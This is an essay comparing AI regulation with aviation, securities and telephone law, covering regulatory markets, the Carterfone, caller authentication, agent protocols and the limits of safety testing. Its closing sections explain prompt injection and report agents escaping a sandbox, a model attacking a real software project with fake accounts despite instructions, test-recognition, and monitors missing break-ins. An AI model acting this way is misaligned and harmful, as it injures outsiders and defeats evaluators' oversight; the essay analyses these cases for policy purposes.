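Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed the model registry, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested a market in regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer covered by the law would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and less intrusive methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the required outcomes.

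An SRO has one rulebook, which its members help to write. A regulatory market would have several, and developers would have no vote on any of them but could change regulator. The government would measure results instead of approving rules. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act somewhat resemble the regulators in such a market, but they would assess a developer's own framework rather than write rules for it.

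Thomas objects that the government could not tell whether the private regulators were doing their job without developing its own tests, which would duplicate the technical work. The problem is worse for catastrophic risks, because disasters are too rare to reveal a bad regulator quickly. Suppose the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per developer per year, and a private regulator has five clients. If the regulator exactly meets that target, it will see one disaster every 200 years on average. A regulator that allowed ten times the risk would see one every 20 years, so the government might license it for a decade or more without noticing anything wrong. Regulatory markets are much better suited to frequent, measurable harms, such as fraud or minor car accidents.

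Competition makes this worse if developers prefer a lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies provide some evidence, because a company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agencies that rate them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that where a third agency, Fitch, took more business from the two that had dominated the market, those two gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Public regulators can compete in the same way. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed the type of bank it owned and so came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it regulated and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Cato recognises the danger of firms choosing lenient regulators and relies on its federal minimum to limit it.

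Other proposals would make private regulation optional and reward developers who accept it. In one "private governance" scheme that Thomas describes, a company that joined a certified private body would get protection from lawsuits. If the body lost its certificate because of one member's carelessness, all of the members would lose that protection, so they would have a reason to watch one another. California's SB 813 would similarly have a state commission license verifiers that could grant legal benefits to the developers they approve. Thomas objects that the private governance scheme would allow bodies with only a few members, which would weaken this peer pressure. He also objects that SB 813 is voluntary and so cannot stop competition from driving developers to spend too little on safety. Bessent opposes protection from lawsuits too, and told a House committee in September that legal liability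 was the best guarantee of safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

### Capture and cartels

With only one regulator, developers cannot shop around, but they may be able to take control of it. FINRA's predecessor, a securities dealers' association that also owned the Nasdaq stock market, resisted such control poorly in the 1990s. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares the dealers almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5. The SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police the market, and the association separated its regulatory arm from Nasdaq and gave outsiders more board seats.

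Thomas argues that rivalry will make AI developers want strict enforcement, since each gains when the SRO investigates the others. The Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, but they all profited from the same weak rule. AI companies might likewise all oppose inspections of their training runs, even if they disagree about a test that only one of them fails.

FINRA's more recent record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used its public database to study American financial advisers. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found another in the industry within a year. The database made the problem visible, but customers and FINRA did not do enough with it to keep many repeat offenders out. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted"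 in the first year after it gained the power to label risky firms that way, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG is not a neutral judge, because it advises law firms in securities cases.

Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than comply. If compliance costs $20 million and FINRA detects one violation in four, complying is cheaper only when the fine exceeds $80 million. For an AI developer worth a trillion dollars, the power to delay a release would matter far more than any fine a self-regulatory organization is likely to impose.

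*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play only a narrow role beside public oversight. An AI SRO would need that oversight more than FINRA does, because it might have about a dozen members, each rich and politically powerful. With so few members, though, a supervisor could watch all of them closely.

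Antitrust law gives developers a reason to want an SRO anyway. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk prosecution, even if the purpose is safety. A statute could permit such agreements under an agency's supervision, and Thomas sees this as the way to stop companies from cutting safety work to keep up with one another. The body Hassabis proposes could even coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

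The securities industry shows how such permission can be abused. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a Dallas broker sue the exchange under antitrust law after it had, without explanation, ordered its members to cut their private wires to his firms. But in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court ruled that fixed commissions, which the SEC had allowed for about 40 years, had been immune from antitrust law because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. A joint slowdown by AI developers could prevent a disaster, but it could also protect the leading companies from newer rivals. To tell which purpose a slowdown was serving, a supervisor would need its own evidence about the danger in addition to what the companies told it.

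## Interconnection and common technical interfaces

The telephone company AT&T could once shut out makers of telephone equipment, much as the New York Stock Exchange shut out the Dallas broker in *Silver*. Interconnection limits that power by requiring network operators to let other networks or devices connect on set terms. It also leaves people free to decide what to connect and what to use it for.

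### The Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Dallas businessman, made the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network. A worker in the field radioed a base station, where an operator placed a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle. The device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. AT&T's terms of service banned any attachment that the telephone company had not supplied, and customers who used a Carterfone could lose their service.

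The telephone regulator, the FCC, struck down the ban in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), finding it unreasonable because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The FCC relied on a 1956 court ruling about the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece. The court had upheld customers' right to use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

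AT&T had argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole. It said outside equipment would divide responsibility for faults, and the makers of that equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC replied that telephone companies could still bar devices that did real harm, publish reasonable standards and revise them as the network improved. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the senior FCC official Bernard Strassburg had made AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network. The network's owner therefore had to show that a device was harmful.

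The decision left open who would judge new devices. AT&T began requiring customers to connect their own equipment through a protective device, which they paid to install and rented by the month, according to the website History of Computer Communications. By 1974 there were nearly 100 kinds of protective device, according to the site's *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. State regulators studied 1,523 equipment problems and concluded in 1973 that customers' own equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the telephone companies'.

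AT&T's worry still had some basis. Phonemate wanted to sell a battery-powered answering machine that plugged straight into the line. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but the machine had a design fault that could harm the network. Phonemate agreed to put protective circuitry inside every machine, which suggested that manufacturers could protect the network without AT&T's rented boxes.

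### Part 68 and the four harms

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal rulebook. A manufacturer showed that a model met technical limits and registered it, and telephone companies then had to let any customer plug it in. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists the four harms that the limits were meant to prevent:

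- electrical hazards to telephone company workers;
- damage to telephone company equipment;
- faults in the company's billing equipment;
- worse service for people other than the device's user and the person at the other end of the call.

Part 68 limited signal strength because a very strong signal can leak into neighbouring wires and disturb other people's calls. Under that limit, modems sold as "56K" could receive only about 53 kilobits per second in the United States.

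The rules covered little else. A telephone with terrible sound could pass, because the FCC left quality to consumer law and competition. The main duty fell on the telephone companies, which had to connect registered equipment. Manufacturers did not have to register, but few people would buy an unregistered telephone that the company could refuse to connect. The FCC credits the programme with lower prices and a wide choice of new equipment, including computer modems. The right to connect clearly let other makers in, since AT&T's own manufacturing arm had previously made almost all of this equipment, but cheaper electronics would have lowered prices anyway.

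Even a simple principle needed detailed technical rules. By 2000, Part 68 had about 130 pages of technical criteria, which the FCC could change only through a formal rulemaking. The FCC allowed some new technologies, including early broadband over telephone wires, through individual waivers. Its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) replaced those pages with a few pages of principles. The FCC handed the technical standards to an industry council and let manufacturers declare their own products compliant, but kept the power to hear appeals and enforce the standards.

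Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (Part 68), a telephone company may temporarily cut off a customer whose equipment is harming the network. It must promptly tell the customer, give them a chance to fix the problem and explain how to complain to the FCC. Part 68 also has some prescriptive rules that require most telephones to work with hearing aids and have a volume control.

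Part 68 is the clearest example in these three industries of regulating an interface instead of an activity. Such a rule can miss harmful uses of the equipment it covers. The fourth harm excludes effects on the person who receives the call, so a machine that plays a fraudulent recording to thousands of people a day could pass every test.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Part 68 opened the telephone network to other companies' devices, but in most places one company still provided all local service. Congress tried to end these local monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

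| Duty | Who had it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection: exchange calls with other networks | All carriers, with stricter duties for the former monopolies | In force, though in October 2025 the FCC proposed ending the stricter duties by the end of 2028 |
| Number portability: let customers keep their number when they change company | Local carriers | In force, and extended to mobile carriers in 2003 |
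| Leasing: rent parts of the network to rivals at regulated prices | The former monopolies | Mostly abandoned after litigation |
| Resale: sell service to rivals at a wholesale discount | The former monopolies | Phased out for the larger companies from 2019 |

Interconnection mattered most, because few people would join a new telephone company if they could call only its other customers. Number portability made it easier for customers to leave their old company by letting them keep their numbers. Before connecting a call, a carrier checks a shared database to see which company now serves the number. Minjung Park (2011) found that after portability began in the United States in 2003, mobile prices fell by about 5% to 7% on medium and large plans and by about 1% on the smallest.

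Leasing was much harder to regulate. The FCC had to decide which parts of the network rivals needed, and it told state regulators to base prices on what an efficient company would spend to build the network with current technology. If a telephone company had paid $1,000 for equipment that would now cost $400, it had to base its price on $400. The former monopolies said these prices discouraged investment, since rivals could rent a successful network cheaply and avoid the cost of an unsuccessful one. Their rivals answered that nobody could afford to duplicate the wires to every house.

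In 1999 the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's list of network parts for lease because the agency had not properly considered which ones rivals needed. The Court upheld the pricing method in 2002, but a federal appeals court rejected revised lists that year and in 2004. The FCC then stopped requiring the leasing of switches, the machines that direct calls, so rivals could no longer offer a complete service on equipment leased at regulated prices. Former monopolies soon bought two of the largest users of leased networks, MCI and AT&T, which had given up its local companies in 1984 under an antitrust settlement.

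Number portability lasted partly because it needed one database and a clear rule, whereas leasing required officials to set prices for another company's property. A duty to connect achieves little if the network's owner can charge whatever it likes, so interconnection rules often come with price controls.

### Price control and common carriage

Most American telephone regulation was prescriptive. For decades, regulators limited telephone companies' profits to a set return on their investment. The FCC oversaw the prices of calls between states, and state commissions oversaw the prices of local calls. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) noted that before the Carterfone decision, Arizona's telephone company had a monopoly on supplying telephones and the state regulated what it charged for them. A company also needed the FCC's permission to build an interstate line or to stop serving a community.

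The Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies, as common carriers, to serve everyone who asked, at "just and reasonable" prices and without unreasonable discrimination. Carter won under these provisions because AT&T had banned his device while allowing its own. Even the clearest case of interface regulation therefore depended on prescriptive law about how a monopoly had to treat its customers.

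Some of this law survives, including the universal service fees that the Supreme Court upheld in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman reported that the agency had removed about 1,274 rule provisions in a year, many of them obsolete. Infrastructure therefore governed the equipment people plugged in, but not the companies that ran the network.

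### Caller-ID authentication

Part 68 did not regulate what people said over the telephone, and cheap internet calling later made fraud easy. Callers can "spoof" a number, so that the recipient's screen shows a number other than the caller's own. In 2019 Congress required telephone companies to adopt a technical standard called STIR/SHAKEN, and the largest had to use it by June 2021.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how call authentication works. The caller's telephone company attaches to the call a digitally signed message that identifies the company and the caller's number and grades what the company knows about the caller. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number, and a C means it knows neither. The recipient's company checks the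 signature and may use the grade to decide whether to block or label the call.

A telephone company needs a certificate to sign calls. A private authority, which the industry set up in 2018, sets the conditions for getting and losing one. STI-GA (2026), the authority's own report, says that industry control lets the system adapt quickly. In 2025 the authority removed and added many companies after FCC orders.

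Only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, although this was a record, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). Calls with an A grade made up 33.8% of the total, up from 25.7% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and uses its own customers' data, which may not represent the whole network. Another vendor, TNS (2026), found that about 85% of calls between the seven largest companies were signed, compared with about 20% for smaller companies. One cause of missing signatures is that the standard works only on internet-based networks, so a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature. TransNexus suspects that some companies route calls this way on purpose to hide who signed them.

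The grades do carry some information. In August 2026, 1.6% of A-grade calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls still gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Some A grades are false. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* counts about 75 investigations in which a spoofed number had received an A. Other A grades are accurate but unhelpful, because a fraudster who rents a real number is entitled to use it.

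In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules on how telephone companies must vet the companies that send them calls. Telephone companies would have to collect and verify information about the senders' owners, finances and past investigations, monitor their traffic and act on warning signs. The FCC conceded that this could be seen as more prescriptive than its recent proposal for vetting ordinary customers. A company earns money from the calls it carries, so it has a reason not to ask where they come from. In one analysis the FCC cites, 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problem calls. Signatures and call-tracing records helped to identify such carriers, but did not make other companies stop dealing with them.

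### Protocols and identifiers for AI agents

AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, need interfaces too. An agent that plans a trip may have to read a calendar, search for flights and pay for a ticket. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, imagines people sending agents to find services, negotiate terms and check that others keep their promises.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. A calendar service, for instance, lists the actions it offers, such as "create an event", and describes each one and the information it requires. The model chooses an action, the application sends a request in a standard format, and the service returns the result. Connecting 10 applications to 100 services could take 1,000 separate connectors without a common protocol,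 but only 110 implementations if each application and service supports the same one.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, including Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google that lets agents exchange messages and tasks. No public agency supervises either protocol the way the FCC supervises STIR/SHAKEN. The MCP specification recommends that users be able to refuse an action and that applications log the tools they use, but the protocol cannot enforce either recommendation.

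With an agent identifier, a website could tell which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a way for agents to sign their requests to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests. As with STIR/SHAKEN, a signature can show which company vouches for a request, but not whether the request is deceptive.

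Hadfield wants governments to register agents as well as models, so that anyone harmed by an agent can find out whom to sue. Private identity schemes can provide this information to their own members, but not to outsiders. As with the model registry, officials could cancel a dangerous agent's registration to shut it out of the market.

Critics of regulation see that power as the danger. *Misalignment by design*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns that infrastructure "readily becomes a choke point for everything built upon or flowing across it". A government that could disable dangerous agents could also disable its critics' agents. The Part 68 procedure for cutting off harmful equipment suggests a partial remedy, because it requires notice, a chance to fix the fault and a right to complain.

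The American government has so far offered standards rather than rules. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal AI testing centre CAISI, began an initiative on standards for AI agents. It also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what each may do. NIST's guidance is voluntary, though other agencies and large customers can write it into contracts as a requirement.

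The European Union's AI Act has a firmer rule on activity logs, requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. But the rule covers only high-risk uses, such as hiring, so it would not normally apply to an agent that books flights. It will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Protocols as disclosures

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who co-wrote the model registry proposal, argues that a protocol is a form of disclosure. When a browser requests a page from a website, it also sends information about what kind of software it is, and the site may respond differently to an automated program. This disclosure is part of how the system works, so nobody files a report with a regulator. O'Reilly regards accounting standards and road signs as protocols too. In each case, police, banks or auditors can inspect messages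 in a known format.

O'Reilly adds that protocols shape markets. Before MCP, AI companies seemed to be competing to own a single dominant platform, as Microsoft did with Windows. A common protocol lets a service work with any company's model, which means many companies can succeed. O'Reilly prefers protocols that become standard through adoption to ones that a committee or a dominant company imposes.

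This adds to the case for disclosure, because a record of an agent's requests shows what the agent did, whereas an annual safety report contains the developer's own account of what it does. But a disclosure made through a protocol can be false as easily as one in a report, since any program can be made to identify itself as an ordinary browser. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent was disguised as Google's Chrome browser. Signatures make such deception harder, but they help only if most honest agents use them and websites treat unsigned requests with suspicion.

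A standard format also does not give a regulator access to the messages. MCP messages pass between an application and a service, and normally only those two parties see them. To inspect them, the regulator would need a legal right to the logs and would have to protect the private information in them.

O'Reilly also notes that protocols spread slowly and are then very hard to replace. Email still uses a 1982 protocol that was designed without a way to verify the sender, and engineers have spent decades adding checks to reduce spam and fraud. This is a reason to build identification into agent protocols early, and for legislators not to make a particular protocol compulsory before they know its faults.

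### What markets will and will not supply

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Alan Chan asks which of these tools companies will build without being told to. Companies have good reasons to build tools that help users control their agents, such as spending limits, previews and ways to undo an action, because people will not buy agents they cannot control. They also have reasons to build tools that let agents interact with websites and with one another.

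Chan expects the market to do less about systemic risks, because customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on everybody else. Suppose many businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker could hide instructions on a supplier's website and hijack all those businesses' agents at once. Companies could pool anonymous records to spot such an attack, or agree on "circuit breakers" to restrict agents in an emergency. But stock exchanges adopted standard circuit breakers only after the SEC stepped in following the 1987 crash.

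Chan also doubts that companies will always make their infrastructure secure, treat rivals' agents fairly or let users move their records elsewhere. For now, Chan wants governments to monitor these problems rather than regulate them. Giving agents a way to prove an official identity is the only task that clearly needs government, because only governments can confirm that their own identity documents are genuine.

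The distinction between user control and systemic risk is sound, but STIR/SHAKEN suggests that monitoring may not be enough. Caller identification was valuable to customers, but phone companies did not adopt it widely until the law required it. Each company paid to sign its own calls, while the benefit went mostly to other companies' customers. Agent identifiers have the same problem where the agent's operator would pay for them and mainly strangers would benefit.

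### Opening Android to rival assistants

The European Union has gone furthest in making a platform connect to other companies' AI. In January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest technology platforms. One concerns Google's duty to give rival AI services free and equally effective access to the features of Android, its phone software, that its own Gemini assistant uses. The other concerns sharing Google's search data with competitors, including chatbot providers.

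Google may take measures to protect Android's integrity only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and Google can justify them, a test similar to the one the FCC applied to AT&T. Requiring free access also avoids the arguments over price that followed the 1996 Act. A similar argument has already arisen over AI chatbots on WhatsApp. Meta barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service in January 2026. After the Commission objected, Meta offered to let them back in Europe for a fee, which raised the question of what fee would be fair.

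A phone assistant needs a broader test of harm than a telephone did. It may read messages, see what is on the screen and make purchases, so it could empty the phone owner's bank account without harming Android. A test modelled on Part 68, which protects the network and other users, would miss this. Allowing Google to refuse access to protect the owner would give it a ready excuse for keeping rivals out. But if Google may refuse access only to protect Android itself, some other rule has to protect the owner.

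### When connection spreads harm

Common interfaces can make AI safer by making it easier to stop using a dangerous model. When Anthropic had to turn off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, a customer whose software used common interfaces could switch to another company's model with less work. A regulator can order a halt more readily if the halt will not also stop hospitals and banks from working. But the replacement may be no safer, and a customer who can switch easily may choose the model with the fewest safeguards.

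Connections also give attackers a way in. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so in the 1960s and 1970s hobbyists and fraudsters could make free long-distance calls by playing the right tones into a telephone. AT&T eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

AI agents have a similar weakness, called prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it may follow a command hidden in the page. Nobody has found a complete way to separate the two. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in any service the agent reads and use them to target any service it can act on, and MCP makes it easier to connect agents to both.

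The designers of the telephone industry's separate channel assumed that only a few trustworthy companies would ever use it, so they built in few checks on who was sending a command. As more companies gained access, criminals did too. In 2017 thieves used the channel to intercept text messages containing security codes and emptied the accounts of some German bank customers. A protocol that is safe among a few known developers may likewise become dangerous when anyone can join.

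A model under test may need to be isolated from almost all other systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their sandbox through its software-package service. A registry of agents would not have stopped them, because they used ordinary internet connections and had no reason to identify themselves. Identifiers help with agents whose operators want to do business openly.

The FCC could reasonably allow any device that nobody had shown to be harmful, because a faulty answering machine would disturb only a few telephone lines before the company disconnected it. The same presumption suits an agent that can only read public web pages, but it is much less suitable for one that can move money or run software on other companies' computers, where a single fault could affect thousands of firms before anyone noticed. The operator of such an agent should have to show that the connection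 is safe. Permissions that let the agent read files but not delete them, or spend only up to a set amount, would limit the damage even if an attacker took control of the agent.

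## How AI differs from aircraft, companies and networks

Aviation, securities and telecommunications law all depend on conditions that regulators seldom had reason to think about, and AI meets only some of them. For example, the FCC could let any registered telephone onto the network because a laboratory measurement of its signal predicted what it would do on a customer's line.

### What a test predicts

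Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that tests cannot show that modern AI is safe, and that the main AI laws overlook this. Their premise is that regulation by testing needs a causal theory linking the test to later use. American crash tests, for example, mostly take place at 35 mph. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its occupants at 35 mph should also protect them at 20 mph, when it slows down less violently. One crash test can therefore represent many other crashes. In drug trials, researchers use the theory that the right dose depends on body weight to decide which patients to include, and doctors use it to apply the results to later patients of similar weight.

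The second premise is that deep learning, the method behind today's large neural networks, provides no such theory. Training keeps whatever patterns in the data improve the model's score, including accidental ones. For example, some earlier models that answered questions about pictures tended to reply "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a".

On this argument, passing a benchmark guarantees little about inputs outside it. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy on six requests, three dangerous and three safe. All the dangerous requests contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refused every request with that word would get a perfect score, but it would still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asked without saying "help". A larger test would expose this shortcut but might miss a subtler one.

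Crash testing is less reliable than this account suggests. Carmakers designed early American airbags to protect an unbelted, adult-sized dummy at up to 30 mph. The airbags passed, but between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Engineers could still see the reason, which was that small passengers sit closer to the airbag and meet it while it is inflating. The regulator allowed weaker airbags and added smaller dummies to the tests. Stanovsky and colleagues reply to critics that an imperfect theory gives regulators something to correct after a failure, and the airbag case supports this.

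Their first premise still sets a stricter standard than drug regulators do. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, although nobody knew how it worked. The trials were useful because the patients in them resembled later patients. Good sampling can partly replace a causal theory, which makes a statistical defence of AI testing possible.

Mathematical proof would be better than either. Stanovsky and colleagues object that even proving that a language model always starts its sentences with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. But that limit concerns the worst case, and chip designers routinely solve large problems of the same class. By 2017, researchers had proved some safety properties of 300-neuron networks built to help drones avoid collisions, but frontier models are far too large for those techniques.

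Aviation regulators are cautious about neural networks on aircraft for similar reasons. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the European agency's plan for certifying these networks emphasises that people must be able to understand the system and intervene.

Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to approve every AI decision in dangerous uses, however well the model scores on tests, and would require warning labels for other uses. They admit that the person may approve decisions without really checking them. Their scheme also regulates uses, so it does little about a model that can help someone attack a power grid but is sold for another purpose.

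### Three million trials without a failure

The statistical defence needs no theory of how a model works. Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3 million trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. The same reasoning implies that aircraft software would need billions of hours of testing, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so millions of trials are practical.

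The result is weaker than it sounds, because if people use the model a billion times a day, one failure in a million still means 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. Those failures would be a nuisance if they were bad recipes, but a catastrophe if they were working instructions for making nerve gas.

Somebody also has to decide whether each trial succeeded. At one minute per answer, checking 3 million answers would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Another model can grade the answers, but if it overlooks a whole category of failure, a clean record is no evidence that those failures are absent.

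Most importantly, the calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them. That alone produces ten failures per million uses, or 10,000 a day, ten times the supposed limit. Attackers make this worse because they do not choose requests at random. If one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, 3 million random trials have a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a request by other means can use it every time and publish it for others.

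Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A model that fails exactly once in a million uses has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. A developer that submitted 20 equally bad versions would have a 64% chance of passing at least once. An examiner therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed. The test questions must also stay out of the training data, and Dave and colleagues note that researchers have documented such leaks.

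### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

Governments license drivers and doctors by examination without a causal theory of the brain. This probably works because examiners know from long experience which human abilities go together, so they can be almost certain that someone who can reverse into a parking space can also recognise a red light. Stanovsky and colleagues instead answer that the law can punish a careless person, whereas punishment does not reform an AI system. That is true, but it does not explain why examinations work for people.

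AI models' abilities are less even. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they usually had the ability but did not use it reliably.

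These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong within four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. The results may also soon be out of date. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release in November.

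Small error rates matter more when a model acts as an agent. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair errors, and their success on long tasks depends heavily on that ability.

Because a model may succeed at a task only some of the time, a regulator should measure its consistency for some uses and its best performance for others, rather than a single average score. A hospital needs a model that reads every scan correctly, so consistency matters. For dangerous abilities, the best performance matters more, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask many times and needs only one good answer.

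### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In a case the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015, Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

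The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied this after an accident of its own. In July 2026, while AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on hacking tasks, the model attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The model had described the real people it was targeting as fictional characters in the exercise.

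Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task with all 16 pieces of evidence in place, it attacked in every run. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An examiner who relied on the model's answers would have badly misjudged what it would do.

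They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Six of the models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Anthropic's newer models did so less often than Mythos 5, and one of them, Opus 5.5, never prepared an attack. But the newer models also mentioned much more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

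A model that recognises a simulation may also behave worse than it would in reality. In 89% of runs, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included the claim that the results it was receiving were fabricated. When AISI tested the model before its release, it completed an attack in about 29% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 6%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. GPT-6 Astra might have been more careful with real targets, but Mythos 5 also treated its targets as simulated when they were real. OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its models' internal work, where nothing was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

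A failed test is therefore better evidence than a passed one, so tests are more useful to a regulator looking for faults than to one issuing certificates. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on real roads. More realism may not be enough, because AISI has also warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage its work only when it is confident of success.

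### Monitoring and looking inside

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of unrealistic tests because it examines real use. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* finds that monitoring is fairly easy once someone has chosen what to measure. It is much harder to decide which changes in a model's inputs matter, or to certify the uses for which a model is reliable. Tracking many measurements also causes false alarms. If a developer tracks 1,000 measurements and each gives a false alarm on 1% of days, its engineers will have to investigate about ten false alarms a day.

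Anthropic's search for earlier break-ins by its models shows how much a monitor can miss. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found the three incidents it disclosed in July. In August 2026 it discovered a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further scan of about 481 million transcripts, in which an automatic filter passed 9.2 million to a Claude model for review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about the past, but one break-in had still gone unnoticed for seven months. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model's mistaken justification would probably have prevented the company's monitor from raising an alarm.

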